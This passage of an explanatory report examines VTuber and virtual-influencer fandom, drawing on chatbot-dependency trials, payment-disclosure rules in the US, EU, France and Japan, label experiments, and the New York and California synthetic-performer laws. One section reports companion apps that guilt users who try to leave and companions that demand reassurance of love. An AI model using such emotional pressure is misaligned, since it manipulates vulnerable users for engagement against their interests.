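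Researchers would have to follow fans over time to find out which comes first, and assess them clinically to diagnose dependency. No published study of VTuber or virtual idol fans seems to do either. None of the 17 studies in the meta-analysis followed people's mental health over months or years. *Affective liquidity, synthetic bonds* (2025) is based on nine months of online observation and 21 interviews with VTuber fans, but it is about how they experience intimacy, not whether their health or finances change.

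### What trials of companion chatbots can add

The closest evidence about cause and effect comes from experiments with AI chatbots, but it is incomplete. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* concludes that researchers have documented dependency-like use in some groups of users but have not established how much of it chatbots cause across the whole population.

Talking to a companion chatbot for a few weeks does not seem to change how lonely the average person is. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or social health, though a study of this size could miss a small effect. Four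 weeks later, 22% of those who answered a follow-up had kept using the chatbot, whereas 62% had kept playing the word games.

A habit is not the same as dependency. By that measure crosswords are more harmful than the companion, yet someone who does a crossword every morning for forty years has usually come to no harm. The participants had also been given a companion they might never have chosen.

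A larger experiment found signs that attachment grew while enjoyment faded. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal workings to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. The more relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion and showed a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

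At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month, and became more interested in having an AI companion in future. These versions had no detectable benefit for users' emotional or social health.

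Kirk and colleagues draw on a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. In a healthy attachment the two usually rise and fall together, but some people with addictions keep wanting what they no longer enjoy. In the trial, 23% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign that dependency is forming.

Only part of that 23% can be attributed to the chatbot's warmth, because the pattern also appeared among users of the cool versions. The warm versions added about one case for every 23 people, or roughly 4 percentage points. "Wanting" meant sadness when conversations ended, which rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. People could be counted without showing that they couldn't stop or that their lives had suffered. Still, the distinction between wanting and enjoying would be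 useful for studying fans. Asking Leila whether she still enjoys the streams might reveal more than asking how many she watches.

Heavy use is harder to study, because researchers can rarely make people use a chatbot for hours. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Those who chose to talk for longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. The trial randomised the type of chatbot and the topic of conversation but not the time spent talking, so a bad month could have led someone both to talk more and to feel lonelier. Every participant also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have felt without one.

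*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness but is closer to fandom, since many users of the platform it studied, Character.AI, talk to fictional characters. The study surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were still deeply engaged reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with others in person. The associations were small. The second survey measured engagement, time with others and well-being at the same time, so users may have lost touch with their friends before turning to the characters.

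In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and a control group for one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. But 84% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. Watching a VTuber seldom replaces asking a colleague for help, although it can take up an evening that someone might have spent with friends.

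The same design would suit fans well. Researchers could pay half of a group of volunteers to avoid their favourite VTuber for a month, then compare the two halves' sleep, spending and time with friends. They would also learn who could not stay away, the part of dependency that surveys measure worst. Fans already face a forced break when a persona ends, but their grief makes it a poor guide to the effects of a voluntary one.

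### Private chat and public fandom

Even a perfect chatbot trial would not settle the question for VTuber fans, because a companion app deals with one person at a time. It answers every message, at any hour, and users tell it things they would not type in front of thousands of strangers. It can also pressure them individually. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them and made affection depend on how much they gave in return. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt when people tried to say goodbye, which kept them talking longer.

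A VTuber can't do this to each of her viewers. Uruha Rushia's jealous act came fairly close, but she performed it for a crowd. A human performer also has to end the stream and sleep. Her fans may make friends in the chat who could notice if they seemed to be in trouble. In these respects fandom is probably safer than a companion app.

Fandom may carry a greater financial risk than chatbot use. Somebody who pays a fixed subscription for a chatbot knows the cost in advance, whereas a fan can keep sending superchats up to the platform's limit, and other viewers see each one. Fellow fans may be good company but may also make it embarrassing to send nothing on a persona's birthday. The chatbot trials did not test that social pressure. They also give little guidance on children, since the trials of Replika and of the warmer and cooler chatbots both recruited adults.

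## Disclosing payment: the rules, compliance and measured effects

Viewers of a VTuber's stream can see what other fans give her, because superchats appear in the chat, but without a payment disclosure they can't see what a drinks company gave her to open a can on camera.

Disclosure matters because payment is a second possible reason for praise. A traveller with no ties to a hotel who calls it the most luxurious she has ever stayed in probably thinks so. If the hotel paid her hundreds of dollars, she may have said it only for the money, so her praise is weaker evidence about the hotel. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, use much the same example in their advice to influencers. A virtual influencer with no performer has never stayed in a hotel, but the team behind her may have picked one because a team member liked it. Followers have less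 reason to believe that if they learn that the hotel paid for the post.

### What the American Guides ask for

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), usually called the Endorsement Guides, are the main American text on disclosing payment. They set out how the FTC interprets section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices, but are not themselves law. An influencer who ignores them has broken the law only if her conduct was deceptive under the statute.

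Breaking the rules can still be expensive. FTC staff say that a case can end in an order to refund consumers, and that the FTC can seek substantial civil penalties from defendants it had formally warned about such practices. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, allows civil penalties for certain fake or misleading reviews and testimonials. The law firm Revision Legal notes that these include some AI-generated ones.

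An endorsement is any promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The endorser doesn't have to recommend anything in words. In one of the FTC's examples, a developer pays a student known as an excellent player to stream its new game, and the stream is an endorsement because the student appears to enjoy the game. By the same reasoning, a VTuber whose avatar looks delighted while playing a sponsored game is endorsing it.

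Before 2023 it was unclear whether these rules applied to characters. Masteralexis, McKelvey and Statz (2021) discussed in a law journal whether the FTC should extend the Guides to computer-generated influencers, with specific rules for "robots", or leave them out. The revised Guides define the endorser as the party whose opinions the message appears to reflect, which "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution". The Association of National Advertisers complained that this was ambiguous and that the FTC should name virtual influencers if it meant only them. The FTC answered in the notice adopting the revision, *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), that the new words cover people who write fake reviews and organisations that do not exist, as well as virtual influencers.

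Because the definition depends on what consumers believe, it does not cover every character in an advertisement. For example, the FTC does not treat a commercial in which two unnamed shoppers discuss a laundry detergent as an endorsement, because the scene is obviously fictional. A detergent song by Hatsune Miku would probably be exempt too, since few people think she has a view on the product. Praise from a hololive performer would not be exempt, because viewers generally take a VTuber's personality for the performer's own. Lil Miquela is harder to classify because some people may mistake her for a real woman giving her own opinion, while those who know what she is may attribute the opinion to her team or to no one.

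An endorser must disclose a connection with the seller if it might affect the weight people give the endorsement and they would not expect it. The FTC calls this a material connection. Payment, free products, family ties, early access to a game and the chance of a prize can all count. Even if most viewers already know about the connection, the endorser must disclose it when a significant minority of the audience does not understand or expect it.

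Whether a paid endorsement needs disclosure therefore depends largely on the setting. A film star paid to praise the taste of a food in a television commercial needs no disclosure, even for a million dollars, because viewers assume that the company paid. A tennis player paid to praise an eye clinic on a talk show does need one, because the remark sounds like ordinary conversation. A stream is much more like the talk show. When a VTuber chats for three hours about her cat, her exam results and a brand of noodles, viewers cannot tell from the format whether the noodle company paid her.

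FTC staff say that US law applies to a video maker in London if it is reasonably foreseeable that the videos will reach and affect American consumers. The same test would also cover a Japanese agency's English-language VTubers. Political advertising, however, is outside the FTC's jurisdiction, so the Endorsement Guides do not apply to a synthetic persona paid to praise a candidate.

### A label that viewers can't easily miss

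A disclosure has to be "clear and conspicuous", which the FTC defines as difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. On social media it should also be unavoidable. An influencer who names her sponsor only on her profile page fails this test. So does one whose disclosure appears only after readers click "more", an example the FTC based on its 2020 case against Teami. A platform's own disclosure tool can also fail if it puts small white text on a pale picture and the text disappears after five seconds.

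A spoken endorsement should also have a spoken disclosure, a visual endorsement should have a visual one, and a video that endorses in both ways should have both. Viewers can join a long livestream at any time and may miss a disclosure made at the start, so FTC staff advise repeating it during the stream or, to be safe, keeping it on screen throughout. They also advise adding it to the description that people see before they click. A label that stays on screen also helps when fans cut VTubers' streams into short clips, because it usually remains visible in clips that leave out the streamer's earlier announcement.

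The FTC does not require specific wording. Its staff think "ad" at the beginning of a post is likely to be clear enough, but that "thank you", "ambassador" or "partner" alone is not. They also discuss a YouTube network that pays its members to review games on behalf of a games company. If the reviewers say "sponsored by" and name the network, viewers may think the network is a neutral third party, so the reviewers should name the game. VTuber agencies are in a similar position, because fans who saw "sponsored by" and the agency's name would not know who wanted the game praised.

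According to FTC staff, research suggests that disclosures do not work for younger children, and wording that adults understand may not work for teenagers. The staff advise taking particular care with endorsements aimed at these audiences, but that leaves open what a seller should do if no label works.

### Who is liable when the endorser is a character

Under the FTC's definition, the endorser may be the character itself, which can't pay a fine. In the closest example in the FTC's Guides, a manufacturer sends the owner of a "dog influencer" a year's worth of dog food coupons and asks for a mention in the dog's feed. The resulting posts are endorsements, and plainly the owner has to add the disclosure. Lawyers also place responsibility for a persona on the people behind it. Crowell & Moring's *Does the FTC’s Recent Influencer Guidance Address Robots?* identifies whoever controls an AI influencer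 as responsible, and Nolan, in *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers*, expects both the creators and the brand to be liable.

Brands have more responsibility than endorsers. A brand is liable for misleading claims in an endorsement and for undisclosed connections with the endorser, and it may be liable even when the endorser is not. In one FTC example, a medical expert honestly calls an acne treatment clinically proven because the company has withheld a larger study in which the treatment failed. Only the company is liable for that claim. The FTC expects brands to instruct their endorsers, monitor them and act when they break the rules. Talent and advertising agencies can also be liable if they hire and direct endorsers who fail to disclose.

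A sponsored stream by an agency's VTuber could therefore expose the sponsor, the agency and the performer to FTC action. FTC staff say enforcement usually focuses on advertisers and the firms that work for them, though the FTC may act against an individual who ignores warnings. The disclosure itself poses little risk to a performer's anonymity, because it identifies the sponsor and not the person behind the avatar.

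The scheme fits an AI-run persona less well. An endorser is liable for claims that they know or should know are deceptive, and Neuro-sama's developer can't know in advance what she will say about a sponsor's keyboard. He would know about the payment, so he could still put a label on the screen, but false praise is harder to prevent. Staff advise brands that can't monitor short-lived posts to approve them before they go out, but nobody can approve an improvised conversation in advance. A sponsor would have to restrict what the system can say about its product or accept the risk.

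### When the seller owns the persona

A seller doesn't need to pay a character it owns, but ownership is a closer connection than payment. In another of the FTC's examples, a physician appears in a television advertisement for an anti-snoring product. Viewers would expect the company to pay the physician a reasonable fee, but they wouldn't expect the physician to own part of the company, so the advertisement has to disclose the stake. FTC staff likewise say that "paid" is not an adequate disclosure for an employee or a co-owner. GX Aura is the VTuber of the browser company Opera, so calling her a paid partner would make her sound more independent than she is.

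Whether such a persona has to disclose anything depends on how obvious the ownership is. Staff say that an influencer who promotes her own brand need not disclose that she owns it if this is obvious, but should if it is sometimes unclear. Crunchyroll-Hime has the company's name in her own, so a recommendation to watch something on Crunchyroll is very unlikely to mislead anyone about her connection to the company. GX Aura's name refers to the browser Opera GX, but only people who have heard of the browser can recognise the connection from her name.

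Nolan sees another possible exemption. The FTC does not count a spokesperson as an endorser if the audience knows the person only as the company's voice and hears no personal opinion. Barbie might qualify when she promotes Barbie products, since everybody knows she exists to sell them. The case for exemption weakens as a character acquires a life outside the advertising. The FTC considers a racing driver who praises tyres an endorser because consumers think of the speaker mainly as a driver. A company that spends two years giving its VTuber hobbies, friends and opinions is trying to make viewers see her as more than its spokesperson, and if it succeeds, it should lose the exemption.

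Ownership can be easy to miss. Lu do Magalu is the public face of the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza, but Nolan lists her alongside Lil Miquela as a character who is her own brand.

### Rules in Europe and Japan

European Union law already prohibits hidden advertising, mainly through the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. However, it is not always clear who in the influencer marketing chain is responsible for what, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2025). The law also covers virtual characters. The European Commission's existing guidance counts virtual entities as influencers, who may be traders themselves or act on a trader's behalf, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025). Only a person or a company can carry a trader's legal duties, so in practice those duties fall on the operator or the brand.

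The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal dated 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), influencers would have to label each communication as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" and use the platform's own disclosure tool. They could not directly urge minors to buy, or to pester their parents. Brands would have to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that influencers comply. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

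The American and European approaches differ most over the label. The FTC lets influencers choose the wording and warns them not to rely on the platform's disclosure tool, whereas the European Commission would fix the wording and make the tool compulsory. Fixed wording is easier for inspectors to check and for viewers to learn. But if a platform's label is too faint to notice, an influencer in Europe could use the tool as required and still leave her followers uninformed, unless she added a clearer disclosure.

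The proposal also seems to leave a gap for personas that sell their owners' goods. It defines influencer marketing as traders using "their popularity among their audience" to promote products in exchange for payment. No one pays a company to promote its own browser through its own character, so the new labels may not apply. It is also debatable whether the popularity belongs to the company or the character. The proposal keeps the general ban on misleading consumers, so the owner still could not pass the character off as an independent fan.

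France acted before the Commission, introducing much the same two labels in its influencer law of June 2023. The law makes the brand, the influencer and any agent jointly liable for damage to third parties. It covers companies as well as individuals, so it should apply to a studio that runs a character. In the UK, the advertising code holds both the brand and the influencer responsible, and regulators expect influencers to make clear when they are advertising their own products.

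Japan, where the largest VTuber agencies are based, has the simplest approach to promotion by virtual characters. Since October 2023 it has prohibited businesses from promoting their goods in ways that consumers would find hard to recognise as the business's own message. The rule binds the business that supplies the goods, not the influencer it hires, so it applies whether the influencer is a person, an animated character or a program. A noodle company would break the rule by secretly paying a VTuber to promote its noodles, or by promoting them through a VTuber it secretly owns.

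### How often influencers comply

In February 2024 the European Commission and the consumer authorities of 22 member states, Norway and Iceland published the results of a check of 576 influencers' posts. *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* (ICPEN, an international network of consumer agencies) reports that 97% of the influencers had posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically labelled it as advertising.

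An influencer who labelled nine out of ten advertisements would presumably not count as systematic, and might appear in the same group as one who labelled none, so the result does not mean that 80% of the advertisements were unlabelled. The authorities still marked 358 of the 576 influencers, or 62%, for further investigation.

Many of the labels were also poor. Only 34% of the influencers put the disclosure where followers could see it without clicking "read more" or scrolling. About 38% used wording such as "collaboration", "partnership" or a general thank-you to the brand instead of the platforms' labels. And 30% gave no company details in their posts, such as a name, email address or registration number, so followers would have had trouble finding out where to send a complaint.

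The figures for influencers who sell their own goods are the most relevant to a persona owned by a company. Of the influencers checked, 40% endorsed their own products, services or brands, and 60% of those disclosed the advertising inconsistently or never. This means 24% of all the influencers checked promoted their own goods without reliable disclosure. Some may have thought it was too obvious that they were advertising to need disclosure.

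The sweep is only a rough guide to synthetic personas. ICPEN gives no separate figures for virtual influencers, and only 28 of the 576 influencers in the sweep posted on Twitch, compared with 572 on Instagram. It is also unclear how the authorities chose the accounts, and they may have picked ones they already suspected.

Outsiders who estimate undisclosed advertising also have to guess which posts a seller paid for. A tag or a discount code strongly suggests payment, but a paid post without such signs looks the same as a sincere recommendation. Inspectors will therefore miss some secret advertisements and may count some honest recommendations as paid. Virtual influencers remove one source of doubt, because a jacket appears in their pictures only if somebody decided to put it there, though that decision may have been about fashion and not money.

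### From label to decision

In theory, disclosure works by activating persuasion knowledge, the awareness of being sold to. Most adults use it on door-to-door salesmen without prompting, but they may not use it on a streamer talking about noodles because they don't realise she is selling anything. Once a label alerts them, they can treat her as they would a salesman.

When a VTuber sponsored by a noodle company puts "ad" on the screen, five things have to happen for the label to affect what a viewer buys. The viewer has to notice the word while watching an animated face, a game and a fast-moving chat. He has to understand that it means the company paid her, not that YouTube is about to interrupt the stream. His belief has to change, which it won't if he already assumed she was paid. He then has to trust her praise less. Finally, that loss of trust has to affect his decision, which it may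 not if he was going to buy noodles anyway and hers are discounted.

Losses at each step multiply. The sweep provides measured rates for two conditions that come before the viewer does anything: 20% of influencers always labelled their advertising, and 34% put the label where people could see it at once. If the two were unrelated, the share who did both would be

0.20 × 0.34 = 0.068

or about 39 of the 576. They probably are related, since someone careful enough to label every advertisement is also likely to do it visibly. The true share could therefore be higher, but it can't exceed 20%.

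Suppose that half of viewers notice a visible label and four-fifths of those understand it. These rates are invented but not especially pessimistic. The label would then inform only 40% of the careful influencers' viewers. If the 6.8% figure is right and all the influencers have audiences of the same size, consistent and visible labelling would inform fewer than 3% of viewers overall.

A disclosure label can therefore have a weak overall effect for different reasons. A bigger label might help if viewers never see the current one, but it won't help if they see it, understand it and buy the product anyway. In that second case, it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong.

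### What "#Ad" does to a virtual influencer's message

*The next hype in social media advertising* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these steps at once. The researchers recruited 250 Instagram users aged 18 to 34, all coffee drinkers, and kept 233 in the analysis. Each person saw one post in which "Jessica", an influencer with a million followers, promoted a brand of coffee. Some saw a picture of the virtual influencer Bermuda, who looks human, and others saw the same picture with an anime filter over her face. With each picture, some versions of the post began with "#Ad".

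People evidently noticed the tag. When asked whether the post was advertising, those who had seen it gave an average of 5.48 out of seven, compared with 3.47 among those who hadn't. The second figure is below the middle of the scale, so without the tag people leaned towards thinking that a coffee promotion by an influencer with a million followers was not an advertisement. The tag also made the message much less credible, again on a seven-point scale:

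| Jessica's appearance | Without "#Ad" | With "#Ad" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 5.24 | 3.47 |
| Anime-like | 4.45 | 3.64 |

Across both versions, credibility fell by about 1.3 points, or roughly one standard deviation, a large effect. It fell further for the human-like Jessica, eliminating her advantage over the anime version. Kim and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that an anime character is so obviously unreal that people suspect a promotion before they see any label. They don't report whether people were more likely to recognise the untagged anime post as advertising, which would have tested this explanation. They also measured how human Jessica looked but not whether participants believed she was real, and some may have taken the human-like version for an ordinary woman.

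People who trust a paid post more because they don't know a company paid for it are making a mistake, so the higher credibility of untagged posts is not a benefit that disclosure destroys. One of the four credibility questions was whether the post was deceptive, so a tagged post could have gained some credibility for honesty. Any such gain was far too small to offset the loss.

The experiment tested the label under conditions that made it easy to notice. The tag came first in a short post, participants were paid to look at it, and the researchers dropped those who failed an attention check. They did not measure purchases, but a rough calculation can suggest the possible effect on the intention to buy. The meta-analysis *How and When Do Virtual Influencers Work?* reports a total link of 0.46 between credibility and the intention to buy (0.10 direct and 0.36 indirect). If those links were causal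 and applied to this post, a drop of one standard deviation in credibility would lower the intention to buy by 0.46 of a standard deviation. If only one viewer in five noticed the label on a real platform, the average drop across the audience would be about 0.09 of a standard deviation, which most experiments are too small to detect. The links come from correlations and the one-in-five figure is a guess, so this is an illustration of how an effect can shrink when few viewers notice the label, not a forecast.

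*Novelty vs. trust in virtual influencers* (2025) reports two experiments that measured engagement and intention to buy. When the sponsorship was undisclosed, human-like characters produced more of both than anime-like ones, apparently because people trusted them more. Disclosure removed this advantage, and the novelty of the anime-like characters began to attract engagement instead. The effect of disclosure also depended on whether the influencer had a huge or small following.

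This result alone does not show that the label reduced anyone's intention to buy, because the advantage could also have disappeared if the other character did better. Research on human influencers makes a reduction more plausible. Earlier studies that Kim and colleagues review found that disclosure lowered people's opinions of the advertisement and the brand, and that people who recognised a sponsored post as advertising liked it less.

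### Whether devoted fans react differently

The coffee drinkers had not encountered Jessica before. Kim and colleagues even excluded anyone familiar with Bermuda, so their result can't show whether strong attachment weakens the effect of a label.

There are several reasons to expect disclosure of payment to reduce trust less among attached fans. A fan who has watched a VTuber for three years may have seen dozens of her sponsored streams and learn nothing from another label. She may also have been happy with things she bought on the VTuber's advice, so that it is sensible to keep trusting her despite the payment. Or she may be so fond of the VTuber that she doesn't want to think about the payment. The first two fans are well informed, and only the third is letting affection interfere with her judgement, but all three would look the same in an experiment that measured only the drop in their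 trust.

On the other hand, fans have more trust to lose. FTC staff think that followers are more likely than other people to rely on an influencer, so the influencer's credibility matters more to them. A fan who learns that a favourite influencer was paid to play a new game might feel more let down than a stranger would. Staff also insist on a disclosure in every sponsored post, even if followers may have seen eight already, because some followers will have missed the earlier ones and strangers can see the post too.

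To separate these possibilities, researchers could measure viewers' attachment to a real VTuber, then show a random half of them a sponsored stream with the label and the rest the same stream without it. They would have to ask viewers what they already believed about the payment, whether they noticed the label, and whether they still trusted her.

They should also allow for fans who react the opposite way. In the Indonesian survey of VTuber viewers, most of those who explained why they paid or might pay said they wanted to show support. Buying a sponsor's noodles also shows support, since good sales may earn the VTuber a second contract. A fan who buys them for this reason has noticed the label, understood it and acted on it, and the disclosure has increased the noodle company's sales.

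## Rules that require sellers to say a persona is artificial

A photorealistic synthetic influencer can label a post as an ad and name the company that paid for it, and followers may still think she is a real woman. Rules on disclosing payment do little to prevent this because they address a speaker's motives, not whether the speaker exists. Several governments now also require people to be told when what they see or hear is artificial. Some of these rules apply only to advertisements, some only when a machine talks to people, and some to any realistic synthetic picture or recording.

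### New York's synthetic performer law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first American law of this kind on 11 December 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). DWT's *New York State of Mind* (2026) notes that the Trump administration unveiled an executive order aimed at pre-empting state AI rules on the same day. New York's law took effect anyway on 9 June 2026.

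The enacted text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), adds the disclosure duty to a 1965 section about a related kind of concealment. The older provision requires people who sell goods for a living to make clear in their advertisements that they are dealers, while the new paragraphs concern who appears in an advertisement.

The law defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset created or modified by computer, using generative AI or "a software algorithm". It must be intended to give the impression of a human performer in a visual or audiovisual performance, and must not be recognisable as any identifiable real performer.

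Because the law mentions software algorithms, it is broader than most AI rules. A studio that models a woman's face by hand in 3D software uses algorithms even if it never uses a generative model. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* warns that the law may therefore extend to traditional visual effects. It may also extend to isolated human features, such as a computer-generated hand holding a phone.

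The law firm Loeb reads the law as covering only performers that purport to be human, not all digital humans, so an anime VTuber would need no label. The wording doesn't fit this case perfectly, since an avatar with an actor behind it correctly gives the impression of a human performance. But a label calling the performer synthetic would mislead viewers about the actor, which is a good reason not to read the law as covering such avatars.

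Because the rule excludes recognisable performers, a fashion company could scan a real model and have AI produce a hundred pictures of her in clothes she has never worn, without labelling them. In *New York Synthetic Performer Law*, Manatt expects some advertisers to consider such "twins", though they would have to follow separate rules on consent and payment for digital replicas.

The duty applies only to a business that produces or creates an advertisement for its own goods or services and has "actual knowledge" that a synthetic performer appears in it. A shoe company that orders an AI-generated model has that knowledge, but a company that buys a finished video from an agency without asking about the performers may not. The rule therefore gives companies some reason not to ask. McDermott advises companies to keep records of what their suppliers told them.

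This wording is hard to apply to paid posts. If a noodle company hires the studio behind a virtual influencer, the company sells the noodles but the studio makes the post. A court would probably hold that the company produced the advertisement through the studio, especially if the company approved the picture. A company that only sent free noodles and hoped for a mention would have a better defence.

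Sellers must disclose the synthetic performer "conspicuously", a word the law does not define. McDermott suggests following the FTC's standard for payment disclosures and offers sample wording such as "They are not real people".

The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the text does not define a single violation. Suppose a company runs one unlabelled video in 100 places. If the whole campaign is one violation, the company owes $1,000. If each placement counts, it owes

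$1,000 + (99 × $5,000) = $496,000

The law names no enforcer and gives consumers no express right to sue, so lawyers expect New York's attorney general to bring the cases. Reed Smith's *Fake performer, real penalty* advises advertisers to comply, wherever they are based, if a New Yorker could see the advertisement.

The law exempts advertisements for expressive works, such as films, video games and streaming content, if the performer appears in the advertisement much as in the work. A trailer for a series with an AI actress therefore needs no label, but an advertisement in which she sells perfume does. The law also exempts audio advertisements and advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. Newspapers, television stations, streaming services and other media that merely carry an unlabelled advertisement are not liable for it.

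### California's law

California's version is Senate Bill 1050, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 16 September 2026. It passed the state Senate by 40 votes to none and the Assembly by 66 to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026). The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), sets no start date, so under the state's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In December 2026, advertisers therefore have to follow only New York's law.

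California defines a synthetic performer as a figure, voice or representation that is made at least partly with generative AI and creates "the realistic impression" of a performance by a human who is not an identifiable person. Unlike New York's definition, California's excludes a character modelled entirely by hand. Jablon and Malouf (2026), in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*, also read the word "realistic" as excluding a stylised android.

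The Californian law is broader in other respects. It covers voices, including those in radio and podcast advertisements. This could affect an AI VTuber with an obviously drawn face, because a generated voice that sounds like a real woman's might count as a synthetic performer on its own. The law also doesn't require that the advertiser actually knew the advertisement used a synthetic performer.

An ad needs a label only if the synthetic performer appears "prominently", which includes standing in the foreground to demonstrate the product, delivering the commercial message, or reacting to it. A generated crowd far behind a car would probably need no label, but a generated passenger who gasps at the car's acceleration would. The disclosure must be hard to miss and easy to understand, with wording close to "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted".

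A platform or broadcaster has to remove an advertisement only after a court has ruled against the advertisement or its creator and the platform or broadcaster has been served with the order. A creator who violates the law commits false advertising. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050* (2026), an analysis of the June version of the bill, explains that public prosecutors can seek injunctions and civil penalties of up to $2,500. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they were injured and lost money, and can obtain only restitution and an injunction. The committee therefore expected public prosecutors to bring almost all the cases, although Jablon and Malouf think the law may give private litigants more scope than New York's does.

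Neither law has special rules for an AI-generated doctor who sells supplements. A companion bill in California would have covered synthetic health care providers, but a committee held it back on 13 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026). SB 1050's general label should still apply to such a doctor. It would tell viewers that the performer is synthetic, but not explicitly that the patients the doctor mentions do not exist.

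### Why the actors' union and the advertisers disagree

SAG-AFTRA sponsored the Californian bill and was the biggest supporter of New York's law, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026). The Assembly committee quotes the union's consumer argument: "People deserve to know who is selling to them." The label shows only that the woman in the video is synthetic. People would need an operator disclosure to learn which company controls her.

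The union's other argument, about work, is that advertisers and consumers should face a clear choice when a company replaces a human performer with a synthetic one. A well-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from 2025 that has appeared in several advertisements. Its creator compared it to Scarlett Johansson. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers* (2026), Senator Angelique Ashby, the bill's author, credits the bill with "disallowing AI to replace real people".

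The law expressly leaves companies free to create and distribute synthetic content, so it protects actors only if labels make synthetic performers less attractive to advertisers. If customers don't mind synthetic performers, the law will still inform them but won't save any jobs, which would be a failure for the union.

Advertising bodies have objected mainly to the breadth of these laws. In *New York synthetic performer disclosure bill draws industry opposition*, Anderson set out the case of the American Association of Advertising Agencies (4As) against an earlier version of New York's bill. She argued that it could cover human-directed work that misleads nobody, such as computer animation, autotune and voiceovers, and that agencies would have to make separate New York versions of national campaigns. The later exemption for audio met part of this objection, but the law still does not distinguish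 an AI-generated figure from one that artists built by hand.

In California, the 4As, the Association of National Advertisers and the American Advertising Federation opposed the bill outright. A coalition led by the technology trade group TechNet (2026) offered in June to accept the bill with changes. It wanted a label only when a synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim or characteristic of the product. Otherwise, it argued, labels would appear on so much harmless content that people would learn to ignore them. One of its examples of harmless content was a synthetic hand that models a product accurately.

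Few shoppers care whose hand is holding a phone, but the coalition's proposed test would exempt much more than hands. If an invented woman posts that she loves a jacket, and the picture shows the jacket accurately, her followers are misled about her but not about the jacket. The test treats this mistake as harmless unless it affects what they believe about the product. California's legislature disagreed and declared that consumers have a substantial interest in knowing when a performance that seems human is synthetic.

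Rules that require sellers to disclose paid endorsements already treat facts about the speaker as relevant. A secret payment for praising a jacket changes how much weight a sensible person gives the praise, even though the jacket is the same. So does the fact that the speaker is artificial and has never worn anything. The comparison is weaker for an artificial fashion model that appears silently in the background, because it isn't offering an opinion.

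The legislature accepted some of the coalition's requests. It removed a reference to "computational techniques" that might have covered colour correction, and exempted accessibility features such as sign language overlays. By August, TechNet (2026) was still objecting that the definition of "prominently" covered purely illustrative figures, and that advertisers would have no chance to correct a mistake before being sued. The legislature rejected its requests for 30 days' notice and for enforcement by the attorney general alone.

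The law may lead to a dispute about free speech. Advertisers say it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). The legislature seems to have prepared for a challenge, because the law calls the label a "purely factual commercial disclosure" consistent with constitutional protections.

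Pennsylvania's legislature took an approach closer to the advertisers'. According to MediaPost's *Pennsylvania Passes Bill Requiring Disclosure Of Misleading AI In Ads* (2026), the bill it passed in October 2026 would require disclosure when AI material misleads consumers about the "nature, origin or authenticity" of the goods or services. Under such a rule, a synthetic influencer holding a real, accurately pictured jacket might well need no label.

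### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, Europe's main rule on disclosing that something is artificial, applies whether or not anything is being sold. It places separate duties on the companies that supply AI systems and on those who use the systems in their work.

A supplier whose system talks directly to people must make sure they know they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first exchange. No notice is needed if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is an AI. Neuro-sama's supplier could probably rely on that exception, since most of her viewers come to see an AI. The exception would not cover a company that ran an anime avatar with a language model while hinting that an actor was behind it, because the avatar would look the same with an actor or a model.

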